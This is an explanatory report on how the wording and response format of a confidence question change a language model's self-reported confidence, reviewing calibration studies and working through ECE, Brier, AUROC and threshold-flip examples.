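# How the Wording and Format of a Confidence Question Change a Language Model's Reported Confidence and the Decisions Based on It

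## How models are asked for their confidence and what the number is used for

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, picking each token from a probability distribution over possible continuations. It usually answers factual questions fluently, whether or not the answer is right. One easy way to judge whether an answer is right is to ask the model, in ordinary text, how likely its answer is to be correct. The model then writes a number such as 85% or a phrase such as "fairly likely". That reply is the model's self-reported confidence, and the part of the prompt that requests it is the confidence question.

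In *On Verbalized Confidence Scores for LLMs*, Yang, Tsai and Yamada (2024) give practical reasons for asking a model to state its confidence. The method works on any model that takes in and returns text, including commercial ones whose internals customers cannot see, and it adds only a few tokens to each reply. Software can then compare the number with a cut-off to decide whether to show the answer, hold it back or send it for checking. Using the number this way assumes that it measures something about the answer. However, different wordings of the confidence question can produce different numbers for the same answer, and it isn't obvious which, if any, to act on.

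### One answer, three ways to a number

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, illustrate the options with the subtraction 952 − 55, for which GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, writes 897. (It is right.)

The simplest option is to request answer and confidence together. The model writes 897 and, directly after it, "61%" or "Medium".

Alternatively, a developer can record the answer first and ask about it later. The second prompt contains the question, the recorded 897 and a confidence question. The model can no longer change the recorded answer, so 897 is now a fixed answer. The developer can ask about it again in as many wordings as she likes, which is called re-elicitation. Setups differ in how much of the earlier exchange the model gets as input. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) asked the confidence question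 in a second round of the same conversation. In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) asked it in a separate chat, by analogy with people, who find mistakes in other people's answers more easily than in their own.

The remaining option needs no confidence question. The model assigned a probability to each token when it wrote 897, and the developer can combine these probabilities into a token score. Providers of closed models often don't release them, though. A more serious problem is that a token score measures the probability of a particular wording, not of the claim it expresses. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, point out that "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" are the same answer to a quiz question. The model's probability is split between them, so either wording alone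 can get a low score. Xiong and colleagues give an example of the opposite error. "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows" is false, but its tokens score well because every word follows naturally from the ones before it.

Papers on the subject often use the name P(True), which refers to two procedures. In the first, researchers read the probабilities directly, without the model having to write anything. Kadavath and colleagues showed a model a question and a proposed answer, followed by the options "(A) True" and "(B) False", and read the probabilities the model assigned to the two labels. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) likewise uses the normalized probability of the token "True". If a model assigns 0.60 to "True" and 0.20 to "False", normalizing over the pair gives 0.75. The second procedure estimates the probabilities by sampling the model's true-or-false reply.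 Tian and colleagues used it for closed models, where they could not see the probabilities.

In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) use P(True) in the newer sense, for a number that the model reports in a second call about a fixed answer, rather than for a token probability. Below, "post-hoc P(True)" refers to either procedure, because both ask about a fixed answer in a later call. However, a token probability can take any value between 0 and 1, whereas written numbers cluster at a few round values, a pattern called heaping. Xiong and colleagues found that written numbers were mostly between 80% and 100% and typically multiples of 5.

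### Scoring the scores

To judge such numbers one needs a set of answers with known correctness. Take five, with invented figures:

| Answer | Reported confidence | Correct? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | yes | 0.01 |
| B | 0.9 | yes | 0.01 |
| C | 0.9 | no | 0.81 |
| D | 0.6 | yes | 0.16 |
| E | 0.6 | no | 0.36 |

Confidence is calibrated if nine in ten of the answers at 0.9 are correct, six in ten of those at 0.6, and so on at every level. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the $n$ answers into bins $B_1, \ldots, B_M$ by confidence, finds the gap in each bin between the share of correct answers and the average confidence, and averages the gaps in proportion to bin size:

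$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

In the table, two of the three answers at 0.9 are correct, a gap of 0.233. One of the two answers at 0.6 is correct, a gap of 0.1. The ECE is therefore 3/5 × 0.233 + 2/5 × 0.1 = 0.18, where zero would be perfect. The result depends somewhat on the binning. Yang and colleagues use 20 bins, while Kadavath and colleagues use ten with an equal number of predictions in each. Tian and colleagues also describe the gap as squared. Small differences in ECE between papers therefore mean little.

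The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. It does not use bins, and a lower score is again better. The last column of the table adds up to 1.35, so the Brier score is 0.27.

If the model instead reports 0.6 for all five answers, three of which are correct, the ECE drops to zero and even the Brier score improves, to 0.24. But the reported confidence no longer helps identify which answers are wrong. Xia and colleagues showed the same problem in a simulation of 100,000 inputs. Half of the answers were right on average, and an estimator that always returned 0.5 had an ECE of 0.00.

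The constant report lacks discrimination, the ability to rank correct answers above wrong ones. Discrimination is usually measured by the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This equals the share of all pairs of one correct and one wrong answer in which the correct answer has the higher confidence, with each tie counted as half. In the table's six pairs, the correct answer has the higher confidence in two, ties in three and has the lower confidence in one, so the AUROC is 3.5/6, or 0.58. Any constant report has an AUROC of 0.5, the same as a coin flip.

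Early AUROC results were poor. In 2023, Xiong and colleagues found an average of 0.627 for GPT-4 across eight datasets when they asked for the answer and confidence together. Meyer and colleagues report 0.956 and 0.937 for two recent models on trivia questions. The earlier tests included arithmetic and professional law, so comparing these results doesn't cleanly measure progress, but the 2023 figure is not a good guide to current models.

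### The threshold rule

The number is mostly used in a threshold rule, which accepts an answer when its confidence reaches a set value. With a threshold of 0.8, the rule accepts A, B and C, of which only C is wrong, and rejects D and E, of which only D is correct.

"Accept" and "reject" mean different things in different systems. Meyer and colleagues envision a system that shows high-confidence content directly and checks, qualifies or withholds the rest. Tian and colleagues mention deferring to an expert, or letting a person skip or override the least confident predictions. A rejected question could also go to a stronger and more expensive model. The right cut-off depends on how bad a wrong acceptance is compared with a needless check.

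The rule depends on both properties in the table. Without discrimination, no cut-off separates good answers from bad. A cut-off can still work if calibration is poor, but 0.8 no longer means that four in five such answers are correct, so the developer has to find a suitable value by trial on labeled answers. That value is specific to the confidence question used in the trial. If someone rewords the question and B's reported confidence falls from 0.9 to 0.75, the score shift is 0.15, and the rule now rejects a correct answer that it accepted before, which is a flip. A shift of the same size in D, from 0.6 to 0.75, would not change the decision because both values are below 0.8.

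### Three things called reliability

The literature uses "reliability" for several properties that can come apart completely, so the word is best avoided.

Sometimes it refers to whether the answer, 897, is right and a user can act on it. Below, we say that such an answer *can be relied on*.

Sometimes it refers to the *repeatability* of the measurement, meaning whether asking about 897 again returns a similar confidence number. A model that always reports 95% has perfect repeatability, but its reports don't help find errors. Reported confidence can also be informative on average and still vary with the wording of the question.

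And weather forecasters use it for one component of the Brier score. Yang and colleagues set out the standard decomposition. With $C$ for the reported confidence and $p(C)$ for the probability that an answer with that confidence is correct,

$$\text{Brier} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[(C - p(C))^2\bigr] - \text{Var}\bigl[p(C)\bigr] + \text{Var}[\text{correctness}]$$

The first term, which forecasters call "reliability" and this report calls *calibration*, works like ECE with squared gaps. The second term, resolution, rewards reports that sort answers into groups with different success rates. The third depends only on how many answers are correct. For the five answers in the table, the sum is 0.037 − 0.007 + 0.240 = 0.270. For the constant report of 0.6, it is 0 − 0 + 0.240 = 0.240. The constant report contains no information about which answers are correct, but it scores better because its calibration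 error is lower by 0.037 and its resolution is lower by only 0.007.

Yang and colleagues use "reliability" even more broadly, to cover calibration, how varied the scores are, and how much their distribution changes with the dataset. None of these is repeatability, so a finding that a prompt gave "reliable" scores in their benchmark doesn't show whether the same answer would get the same score twice.

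### What the first studies found about prompts

Researchers noticed early that the form of the question matters. Kadavath and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, tested text predictors that had not yet been trained to act as assistants. When a multiple-choice question listed its options with letters, the largest models' probabilities matched their accuracy well. Calibration was worse when the model had to write out the chosen option in full, and replacing one option with "none of the above" harmed both accuracy and calibration. P(True) also depended on the prompt. Without worked examples, it was typically close to 50%, although it still separated correct from incorrect answers. Adding examples mainly improved its calibration and did less to improve how it ranked correct answers above incorrect ones. The researchers also note that their prompt with a fixed set of examples was the first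 one they tried.

Lin and colleagues instead trained GPT-3 to state its confidence on arithmetic problems. The trained model did about equally well with numbers and with word labels. Arbitrary names for the confidence levels, such as "john" and "sam", worked very slightly better than "lowest" to "highest". After training, the labels seem to work only as codes for confidence levels, regardless of their everyday meaning.

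Tian and colleagues studied models further trained on human feedback, the kind most people use. They found that stated confidence was often better calibrated than probabilities estimated by sampling. Calibration also depended on how the model was asked. For GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA trivia questions, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.068 when the model gave its answer and probability together and 0.131 when it gave the probability in a second round. Asking for four guesses instead of one, each with a probability, cut the ECE on science exam questions from 0.234 to 0.065.

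Xiong and colleagues found less encouraging results. They compared five prompting strategies, and none was consistently best. Asking for confidence in a separate chat had the steadiest advantage on GPT-4, while requesting several guesses did best on GPT-3.5. With all five, the reported confidence was of limited use for picking out wrong answers.

Yang and colleagues suspected that the two groups disagreed about whether stated confidence is well calibrated because they had asked for it differently. They ran 17 prompts, including some from both papers, on 11 models and 10 datasets. The basic prompt from Tian and colleagues gave better calibrated scores than the one from Xiong and colleagues, especially on large models, but no prompt worked well for every model. A prompt that combined a request for a probability, a longer explanation and five examples brought the larger models' stated confidence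 to within 7 percentage points of their accuracy on average, but it made small models' calibration worse. The smallest model often copied a confidence value from the examples, and the researchers discarded those replies.

These comparisons are good evidence that prompts matter, but they don't establish what the prompts change. In most of them, the model gave its answer and confidence in the same reply, so a new prompt could change the answer too. Xiong and colleagues report such a case on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. With the plain prompt, GPT-4 had an ECE of 0.31 and an AUROC of 0.81. When the prompt told the model to reason step by step, the ECE fell to 0.064 because the answers improved. The model now solved 93.6% of the problems and reported 100% confidence on every problem, including those it got wrong. Its confidence therefore no longer helped distinguish right answers from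 wrong ones, and the AUROC fell to 0.5.

Lin and colleagues avoided this by keeping GPT-3's original answers in all their experiments, and P(True) always concerns an answer already given. But they and Kadavath and colleagues compared averages over whole datasets, and an average can stay the same while individual scores change. A threshold rule acts on individual scores, so measuring how rewording affects them requires recording each answer once, changing only the confidence question, and comparing the scores answer by answer. Meyer and colleagues did this with two models, and between 4% and 9% of the answers crossed a threshold of 0.8.

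## Re-asking two models about the same 99 answers

The fixed-answer experiment by Meyer and colleagues takes up one short subsection of a September 2026 preprint. Most of the paper compares how well easily obtained confidence signals predict whether an answer is correct. The experiment is worth examining in detail because its design is about as simple as such a test can be and its sample is small enough to reason about individual answers.

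The researchers drew 100 questions at random from the first 1,000 in TriviaQA's validation set and put them to two models, DeepSeek Flash and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. Each model gave a short answer and a confidence in one reply, and the answer then stayed fixed. In a second call, the model reported a post-hoc P(True) for the recorded answer, which is the baseline for the comparison. The researchers then asked about the same answer in two more ways. In the "paraphrase", they asked for the probability that the answer is correct on a scale from 0 to 100. In the "reversed scale", they asked for the probability that the answer is *in*correct and subtracted the reply from one. A model that consistently puts an answer at 90% should score 0.9 all three times.

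### Which answers were wrong

TriviaQA lists accepted spellings for each answer, and software marks a reply wrong if it matches none of them. The software marked 86 of DeepSeek's 100 answers correct and 88 of Sonnet's. The researchers then read every answer marked wrong and found that some were plainly right. For example, the software had not matched "Hazell" with "James Hazell", and the benchmark lists ten Grand Slam titles for the tennis player Jimmy Connors, who won eight. They changed four DeepSeek answers and three Sonnet answers to correct. They also dropped a question about the origin of French fries for both models because they considered the reference answer disputed. That leaves DeepSeek with 90 correct and 9 wrong answers, and Sonnet with 91 and 8.

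The audit reclassified five of DeepSeek's 14 apparent errors as correct. Without it, a correct answer given with high confidence but mislabeled as wrong would have looked like overconfidence. However, the audit covered only answers marked wrong. A wrong answer that happened to match an accepted spelling still counted as correct, so the audit could raise the measured accuracy but never lower it. I expect few such cases in trivia, but with only eight or nine errors per model, even one would matter.

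This comparison of the confidence signals uses the audited answers. "Support" is the share of three extra answers to the same question that matched the original answer, and "combined" is the plain average of support and the confidence stated with the original answer. The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is the average error rate among accepted answers as the confidence cut-off moves from strict to lax, so lower is better.

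| Model | Signal | Brier | ECE | AUROC | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Stated with the answer | 0.042 | 0.029 | 0.956 | 0.009 |
| DeepSeek | Post-hoc P(True) | 0.132 | 0.133 | 0.920 | 0.012 |
| DeepSeek | Support | 0.057 | 0.064 | 0.765 | 0.046 |
| DeepSeek | Combined | 0.040 | 0.032 | 0.973 | 0.007 |
| Sonnet | Stated with the answer | 0.049 | 0.048 | 0.937 | 0.009 |
| Sonnet | Post-hoc P(True) | 0.061 | 0.075 | 0.959 | 0.007 |
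| Sonnet | Support | 0.148 | 0.144 | 0.790 | 0.033 |
| Sonnet | Combined | 0.069 | 0.075 | 0.926 | 0.010 |

The confidence stated with the answer did well for both models. DeepSeek's P(True) ranked answers nearly as well but was far too low, averaging 0.776 though 90.9% of the answers were right. Average confidence can't differ from accuracy by more than the ECE, so DeepSeek's confidence stated with the answer must have averaged at least 0.88 (own arithmetic). Moving the confidence question to a later call therefore lowered the average by at least 0.10, more than any of the equivalent prompts moved it. For Sonnet, P(True) ranked answers better than the confidence stated with the answer.

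Support was the weakest signal for ranking. All three extra answers repeated the original mistake for four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight, so agreement can simply reflect a consistent error. Averaging support with stated confidence seemed to help DeepSeek and hurt Sonnet, but the researchers' 95% intervals for the changes all include zero. The interval for the change in AUROC runs from −0.029 to 0.086 for DeepSeek and from −0.089 to 0.063 for Sonnet.

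High AUROC values on trivia may not carry over to other tasks. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) reports AUROCs of only 0.51 to 0.61 for P(True) with three models answering questions about tables. Meyer and colleagues also had DeepSeek write 100 biographical claims about 20 people and give its confidence in each. They could settle 88 of the claims from Wikipedia, which supported 83 (average confidence 0.919) and contradicted five (average 0.830). One of those five had a confidence of at least 0.90. They didn't re-ask about these claims, so the rewording results come only from trivia questions.

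### How far the scores moved

The table compares each new confidence question with the original P(True). The paper gives percentages, which convert to whole numbers of answers out of 99. The intervals in the last column were calculated for this report.

| Model | New question | Mean absolute shift | Shifts of 0.2 or more | Flips at 0.8 | 95% interval for flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Paraphrase | 0.084 | 9 (9.1%) | 9 (9.1%) | 4.9–16.4% |
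| DeepSeek | Reversed scale | 0.043 | 4 (4.0%) | 4 (4.0%) | 1.6–9.9% |
| Sonnet | Paraphrase | 0.053 | 6 (6.1%) | 4 (4.0%) | 1.6–9.9% |
| Sonnet | Reversed scale | 0.066 | 7 (7.1%) | 6 (6.1%) | 2.8–12.6% |

These are Wilson intervals, which *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends for small samples and *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) prefers for yes-or-no data. They describe how much the flip rate might differ with other TriviaQA questions, but not with other wordings or kinds of task.

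DeepSeek had nine flips under the paraphrase and four under the reversal, which is weak evidence that the paraphrase disturbs it more. Both counts come from the same 99 answers, and the paper doesn't report how many flipped both times. An exact McNemar test, which compares two rates measured on the same items, gives a p-value above 0.06 for every possible overlap (own arithmetic).

The two columns may count different answers, even for DeepSeek, where the totals match. A small change in confidence near 0.8 can move an answer across that threshold, while a large change far below it may not.

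It matters to users whether a flip causes a needless check or lets an error through, but Meyer and colleagues don't report which answers flipped or in which direction. DeepSeek made nine errors and had nine flips under the paraphrase, so the flips could include all of its errors or none. DeepSeek's original P(True) was too low, so a paraphrase that raised the scores of correct answers would have improved the decisions, but the table would still count each improved decision as a flip.

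AUROC partly shows whether the new scores were better or worse. DeepSeek's rose from 0.920 to 0.944 with the paraphrase, while Sonnet's fell from 0.959 to 0.927 and 0.909 with the two new questions. But a single wrong answer could account for any one of these changes. DeepSeek's 90 correct and 9 wrong answers form 810 pairs, and its gain of 0.024 corresponds to about 19 of them. Each wrong answer is in 90 pairs, so one could produce the whole gain by falling below 19 correct answers that it used to outrank. Sonnet's losses correspond to about 23 and 36 of 728 pairs. The researchers give no intervals for these changes, but the intervals for the combined signal are wide enough to suggest that differences of this size mean little.

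A check of similar size in *Look It Up* (2025) points to more stability. The paper compared two wordings of a request for confidence between 0 and 1 on 100 questions, using GPT-5 and a Claude Sonnet model. It found correlations of 0.84 to 0.88 and interpreted them as a sign that the scores were reasonably stable. The two findings are compatible because a correlation ignores any shift that affects all scores equally. If every score fell by 0.1, the correlation would be perfect, but many answers could still fall below a threshold.

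### Asking for the chance of being wrong

The reversed question relies on the rule that an answer's probabilities of being correct and incorrect must add up to one. *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (2026), which applies the same test to simulated opinions, cautions that separate calls give the model separate contexts, so the rule alone does not force the two reports to agree. A mismatch makes the scores inconsistent as a set, which is a problem for anyone who uses them interchangeably, but it isn't a contradiction within one reply.

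The reversed version can also fail if a model misreads "incorrect" as "correct" and writes 95% for an answer it considers almost certainly right. Subtracting this from 1 gives a score of 0.05 instead of the expected 0.95, a shift of 0.9. Four such errors would account for 3.6 of the 4.3 points of total movement in DeepSeek's 99 scores, and DeepSeek had exactly four shifts of 0.2 or more. There is no direct evidence that this happened, but the published averages can't distinguish a few misread questions from a general change in reported confidence, and a developer would deal with the two differently.

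*Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) reports a related test with a control for random variation. The items had three possible labels, such as whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each of 480 pairs of questions asked separately for the probability that a label applied and the probability that it did not. For Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight language model, the sum of the two written probabilities differed from one by 0.122 on average. In 57 pairs, both probabilities fell on the same side of 0.5, so a rule with that cut-off would have accepted both a statement and its negation, or rejected both.

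Li and colleagues also tested Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text. It missed by 0.064, close to the shifts that Meyer and colleagues found with their reversed question. Li and colleagues sent Jev every question twice and estimated that random variation alone would produce a miss of only 0.013, so most of Jev's inconsistency has some other cause. They have no such baseline for Qwen's 0.122 because they did not repeat the calls for its written probabilities.

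They also did not include an ordinary paraphrase, and they mention an earlier audit of Jev in which negation caused no larger misses than rewording did. Meyer and colleagues included the paraphrase but not the repeat. In their data, reversing the question changed DeepSeek's scores less than paraphrasing it did, but changed Sonnet's more, so there is no consistent sign that reversing a question has a larger effect than rewording it. The effect may also depend on the model. Li and colleagues cite a comparison with human judges in which GPT-5's probabilities for a statement and its complement summed to almost exactly 1.

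### What else could have moved the scores

Meyer and colleagues write that the flips happened "solely because of the prompt". Their design can't show this, because they never asked the original confidence question a second time. If a model gives 0.75 in one call and 0.85 in the next with identical wording, some answers flip without any rewording, and Meyer and colleagues would have attributed those flips to the new prompt.

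This is a real possibility for Sonnet. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each token, and the researchers ran Sonnet at the provider's default because the service did not let them set it. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5* page confirms that requests to set the temperature return an error. An older Anthropic API reference gives a default of 1.0, the top of the range, but that may not be the default for Sonnet 5.

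Meyer and colleagues report a temperature of 0 for DeepSeek's confidence calls, but that setting may have had no effect. According to DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* documentation, its models reason before answering unless the developer turns this off, and in that mode the service accepts a temperature setting but the setting has no effect. The researchers don't report whether they turned reasoning off. Even if the temperature was 0, the same prompt would still need to be repeated to check for variation. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), identical prompts at temperature 0 produced distinct outputs in about 24% of runs with gpt-4o-mini and 9% with a small Llama model. Those outputs were whole texts, and a two-digit number may well vary less. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends testing both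 identical and reworded prompts, whatever the temperature.

The paraphrase may have changed the response format as well as the wording. It asked for a number from 0 to 100, while the original P(True) prompt may have asked for a number from 0 to 1. The paper doesn't include the original prompt, although the researchers put their prompts in a supplementary repository. A change in format might explain why the paraphrase had a larger effect than the reversal on DeepSeek, but it would not explain why the reversal had the larger effect on Sonnet.

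The researchers report flips only at a threshold of 0.8, so the rates at 0.7 or 0.9 could be quite different. DeepSeek's average P(True) of 0.776 is close to that threshold, which suggests that a small shift could flip many answers, but the average could also come from a mixture of high and low scores with few in between. Had DeepSeek reported 0.776 every time, its Brier score would have been 0.100, which is better than the actual 0.132. If correct answers had the higher average score, as the AUROC suggests, the scores must therefore have had a standard deviation of at least about 0.18 (own arithmetic).

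The experiment shows that two requests for confidence in the same recorded answer can lead to opposite decisions. This happened for at least four of the 99 answers in every comparison. The experiment only suggests that the wording was responsible. A developer with a 0.8 rule needs to know the cause before choosing a remedy, because averaging several identical calls would reduce random variation but would not remove an effect of the wording.

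## Larger tests of rewording and why some find stable scores

Xia and colleagues tested rewording on a much larger scale than 99 answers and two models, using eleven models, ten ways of estimating confidence and 1,000 short factual questions from each of four datasets. In their main test, they reworded the request for the answer, and the confidence scores that models wrote barely changed. When they reworded the confidence question itself, in an appendix, the scores changed about six times as much.

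### Measuring how far a score moves

Suppose a developer has $N$ answers and collects a confidence score for each one under $M$ equivalent prompts. Xia and colleagues take the standard deviation of each answer's $M$ scores, average these over the answers and subtract the result from one:

$$\text{robustness} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{Std}(c_{i1}, \ldots, c_{iM})$$

One of their examples is GPT-4o's answer "Kiki", the correct name of the frog in the children's series *Hector's House*. Seven confidence questions about this answer produced scores of 0.90, 0.90, 0.70, 0.70, 0.70, 0.05 and 0.95. The standard deviation is 0.28, so the robustness for this answer is 0.72. A threshold of 0.8 would accept the answer under three questions and reject it under four.

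Scores between 0 and 1 can't have a standard deviation above 0.5, so the lowest possible robustness is 0.5, not 0. A robustness of 0.72 is therefore worse than it may sound. The published values are easier to interpret when converted back to standard deviations.

### Rewording the request for the answer

In the main test, the researchers asked each question with ten different instructions, such as "Answer the question with minimal words". They kept only the instructions that led to an answer GPT-4o judged to have the same meaning as the original answer. Then they asked for confidence, always in the same words. Robustness for the written confidence scores averaged 0.986, which is a mean standard deviation of 0.014.

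This is roughly what one would expect, because when the model reports its confidence, it sees nearly the same recorded answer and exactly the same confidence question, whichever instruction came first. Xia and colleagues give the same explanation. The test shows that confidence doesn't depend much on how someone originally asked for the answer, but it has little bearing on what happens when a developer edits the confidence question.

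The robustness figure also counts only the instructions that led to an equivalent answer. These made up 64% of the instructions on PopQA, the hardest of the four question sets, compared with 88% on TriviaQA. Leaving out the rest is reasonable, because a new answer should get a new score, but it means the figure doesn't reflect how often rewording changed the answer itself.

The average can also hide extreme cases. When Mistral-123B was asked to name the element with the symbol Ti, its written confidence in the same response was 1.00 after five of the instructions and 0.00 after the other five. That gives a standard deviation of 0.5, the largest possible. If 2.8% of answers varied this much and the rest didn't vary at all, the mean standard deviation would still be 0.014 (this report's calculation).

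### Rewording the confidence question

In the appendix test, the researchers kept the request for the answer the same and used seven confidence questions. Robustness fell to 0.913. The table gives the results as mean standard deviations.

| Question set | Request for the answer reworded | Confidence question changed |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.015 | 0.093 |
| PopQA | 0.016 | 0.105 |
| SciQ | 0.010 | 0.072 |
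| TriviaQA | 0.015 | 0.079 |
| Average | 0.014 | 0.087 |

The left column can serve as the control that Meyer and colleagues lacked. It comes close to asking the same confidence question repeatedly about the same answer, and the scores hardly change. The researchers also used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable token, to keep random variation out of the comparison. Most of the variation in the right column must therefore come from changing the confidence question.

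But the seven questions also differed in response format. Some asked for a number from 0 to 1, others for a percentage or a number from 0 to 10, and two for a phrase such as "Highly Likely", which the researchers converted to a number. One question was meant to differ only in using the word "certainty", but as printed it also changes the scale from 0–1 to 0–10. Only two of the 21 pairs of printed questions change the key word and keep the scale. The 0.087 therefore reflects changes in both wording and response format, and it probably overstates the effect of rewording alone. Scores from questions that differed in scale or key word correlated better with each other than with scores converted from phrases.

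This distinction also explains why the result for written confidence reversed between versions of the paper. In the first version, which covered nine models and five methods, the main test changed the confidence question for written confidence but the request for the answer for the other methods. Written confidence was the least robust method, and the abstract listed poor robustness to rewording among the main findings. In the current version, the main test rewords the request for the answer for every method, and written confidence is among the most robust.

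### A score that never moves

Robustness is easy to achieve if the score doesn't depend on anything. Xia and colleagues therefore add two measures that compare different answers to one question. A model answers the question ten times, and GPT-4o groups the answers by meaning. *Stability* is calculated like robustness, but from the scores of the answers in the largest group, which all mean the same. *Sensitivity* measures how much the score changes when the meaning does. If $D(A, B)$ is the average absolute difference between scores in groups $A$ and $B$, and $L_i$ and $S_i$ are the largest and smallest groups for question $i$, then

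$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \bigl|D(L_i, S_i) - D(L_i, L_i)\bigr|$$

For example, when asked what the human egg cell leaves shortly before fertilization, GPT-4o gave the correct answer, "ovary", eight times and "Fallopian tube" twice. Its written confidence was 0.90 for every "ovary" and for one "Fallopian tube", and 1.00 for the other, which gives perfect stability but a sensitivity of only 0.05. P(True), read from token probabilities, was 1.00 for every correct answer and 0.00 for both wrong ones, so its stability and sensitivity were both perfect.

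The usual scores can fail to show this difference. Besides the estimator that always returns 0.5, the researchers' simulation includes one whose confidence depends on the question but not on the answer. Each question has a random difficulty $d$ between 0 and 1 and ten answers, each correct with probability $1-d$, and the estimator reports $1-d$ for all ten. Its stability is 1 and its sensitivity is 0, yet it has an ECE of 0.01, a Brier score of 0.17 and an AUROC of 0.83.

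These values follow from a short calculation. Write $p = 1-d$, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The expected squared error at a given $p$ is $p(1-p)$, which averages 1/6. Correct answers come more often from easy questions, so $p$ has density $2p$ among correct answers and $2(1-p)$ among wrong ones. The chance that a random wrong answer has a score below $p$ is then $2p - p^2$, and

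$$\text{AUROC} = \int_0^1 2p\,(2p - p^2)\,dp = \frac{4}{3} - \frac{1}{2} = \frac{5}{6}$$

Real methods can behave this way too. P(IK), short for "I know", comes from a small classifier that reads the model's internal state at the end of the question, before any answer exists, so its sensitivity is zero by design. The table shows averages for the instruction-tuned models on PopQA. Platt scaling here passes the token score through an S-shaped curve fitted to labeled answers.

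| Method | ECE | AUROC | Robustness | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written confidence | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.98 | 0.08 |
| P(True) | 0.31 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.26 |
| P(IK) | 0.08 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.00 |
| Token score | 0.41 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.21 |
| Token score with Platt scaling | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

Written confidence was very robust here but also very poor. It differed from accuracy by 59 percentage points on average, and it was much worse than P(True) at ranking right answers above wrong ones. P(IK), which doesn't use the answers, was also far better than written confidence at predicting which answers would be right.

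An estimator that ignores the answer can still be informative when a threshold rule receives one answer per question, although Xia and colleagues call such an estimator uninformative in practice. In the simulation, a rule that accepts answers at 0.8 or above would accept only answers to easy questions, and 90% of them would be correct, compared with 50% overall (own arithmetic). Ignoring the answer is a serious defect when a system has to choose between several answers to one question or check an answer from another source.

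Sensitivity also has a limitation, because it measures the size of a change in confidence but not its direction. When asked which lens is thicker at its edges, Llama-70B gave both "convex" and "concave" among its sampled answers. Its written confidence was 1.00 for "convex", which is wrong, and 0.00 for "concave", which is correct, yet this gave a perfect sensitivity of 1. On average, the sensitivity of written confidence was almost the same when one group of answers was right and the other wrong (0.089) as when both were right or both wrong (0.084). For P(True), the corresponding values were 0.347 and 0.231.

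Across all methods and models, more robust scores tended to have lower AUROC (Kendall's tau = −0.33, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.27). Ignoring ties, the more robust score was worse at ranking answers in about two out of three comparisons.

Part of the reason is that a method can become more robust simply by using a narrower range of numbers. In the table, Platt scaling raises the token score's robustness from 0.95 to 0.99 and cuts the standard deviation to about a fifth. But the fitted curve preserves the order of the scores, so the AUROC stays at 0.83. If the developer applies the same curve to the threshold, every answer gets the same decision as before, so the same decisions still flip.

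Most of the models behind these figures are older or fairly small open-weight ones, such as Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5. Steady but poor scores may therefore be less of a problem with current systems, such as the two that Meyer and colleagues tested.

### Correlations and rankings between two wordings

The correlations of 0.84 to 0.88 in *Look It Up* come from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which are much newer than most of the models above. An invented example shows that a high correlation can go with many flips, and a poor one with none:

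| Answer | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| C | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| D | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| E | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.95 |

The second wording lowers every score by 0.1. Its scores have a correlation of 1 with those from the first wording, but the change moves three of the five answers below a threshold of 0.8. The third wording nearly reverses the order of the scores, giving a correlation of −0.92 with the first, but moves no answer across the threshold.

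Even with no general shift up or down, individual scores can change considerably when the correlation is 0.84. Predicting the second score from the first with a straight line leaves errors with a standard deviation about 54% as large as that of the scores. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, the errors have one of about 0.11, which is larger than any of the average shifts that Meyer and colleagues found.

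In the main experiment of *Look It Up*, models reported their confidence while answering the question, rather than rating an answer already recorded. If the wording check worked the same way, some answers may have changed between the two wordings. In that case, the correlations would understate how consistent the scores are for a fixed answer.

There is another reason to be cautious about the paper's confidence data. With web search turned on, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 86.8% of the questions correctly, but the paper reports a Brier score of 0.41 and attributes it to overconfidence. A model that always reported 100% confidence would score only 0.132 at that accuracy. To reach 0.41, the model would have had to report low confidence in many correct answers (own arithmetic), so either one of the figures or the explanation is wrong.

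*When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) kept the answers fixed more strictly. The test used multiple-choice questions and five open models with at most about 8 billion parameters. For each question, the software calculated the average log-probability of the tokens in each option and recorded the option with the highest average. The same model then received one of two prompts about that choice. One asked whether the proposed answer was correct, and the other presented the task as an audit. Both called for "True" or "False", and the software read the probabilities of the two words directly. Because this involved no sampling, random choice of tokens can't explain a difference between the prompts.

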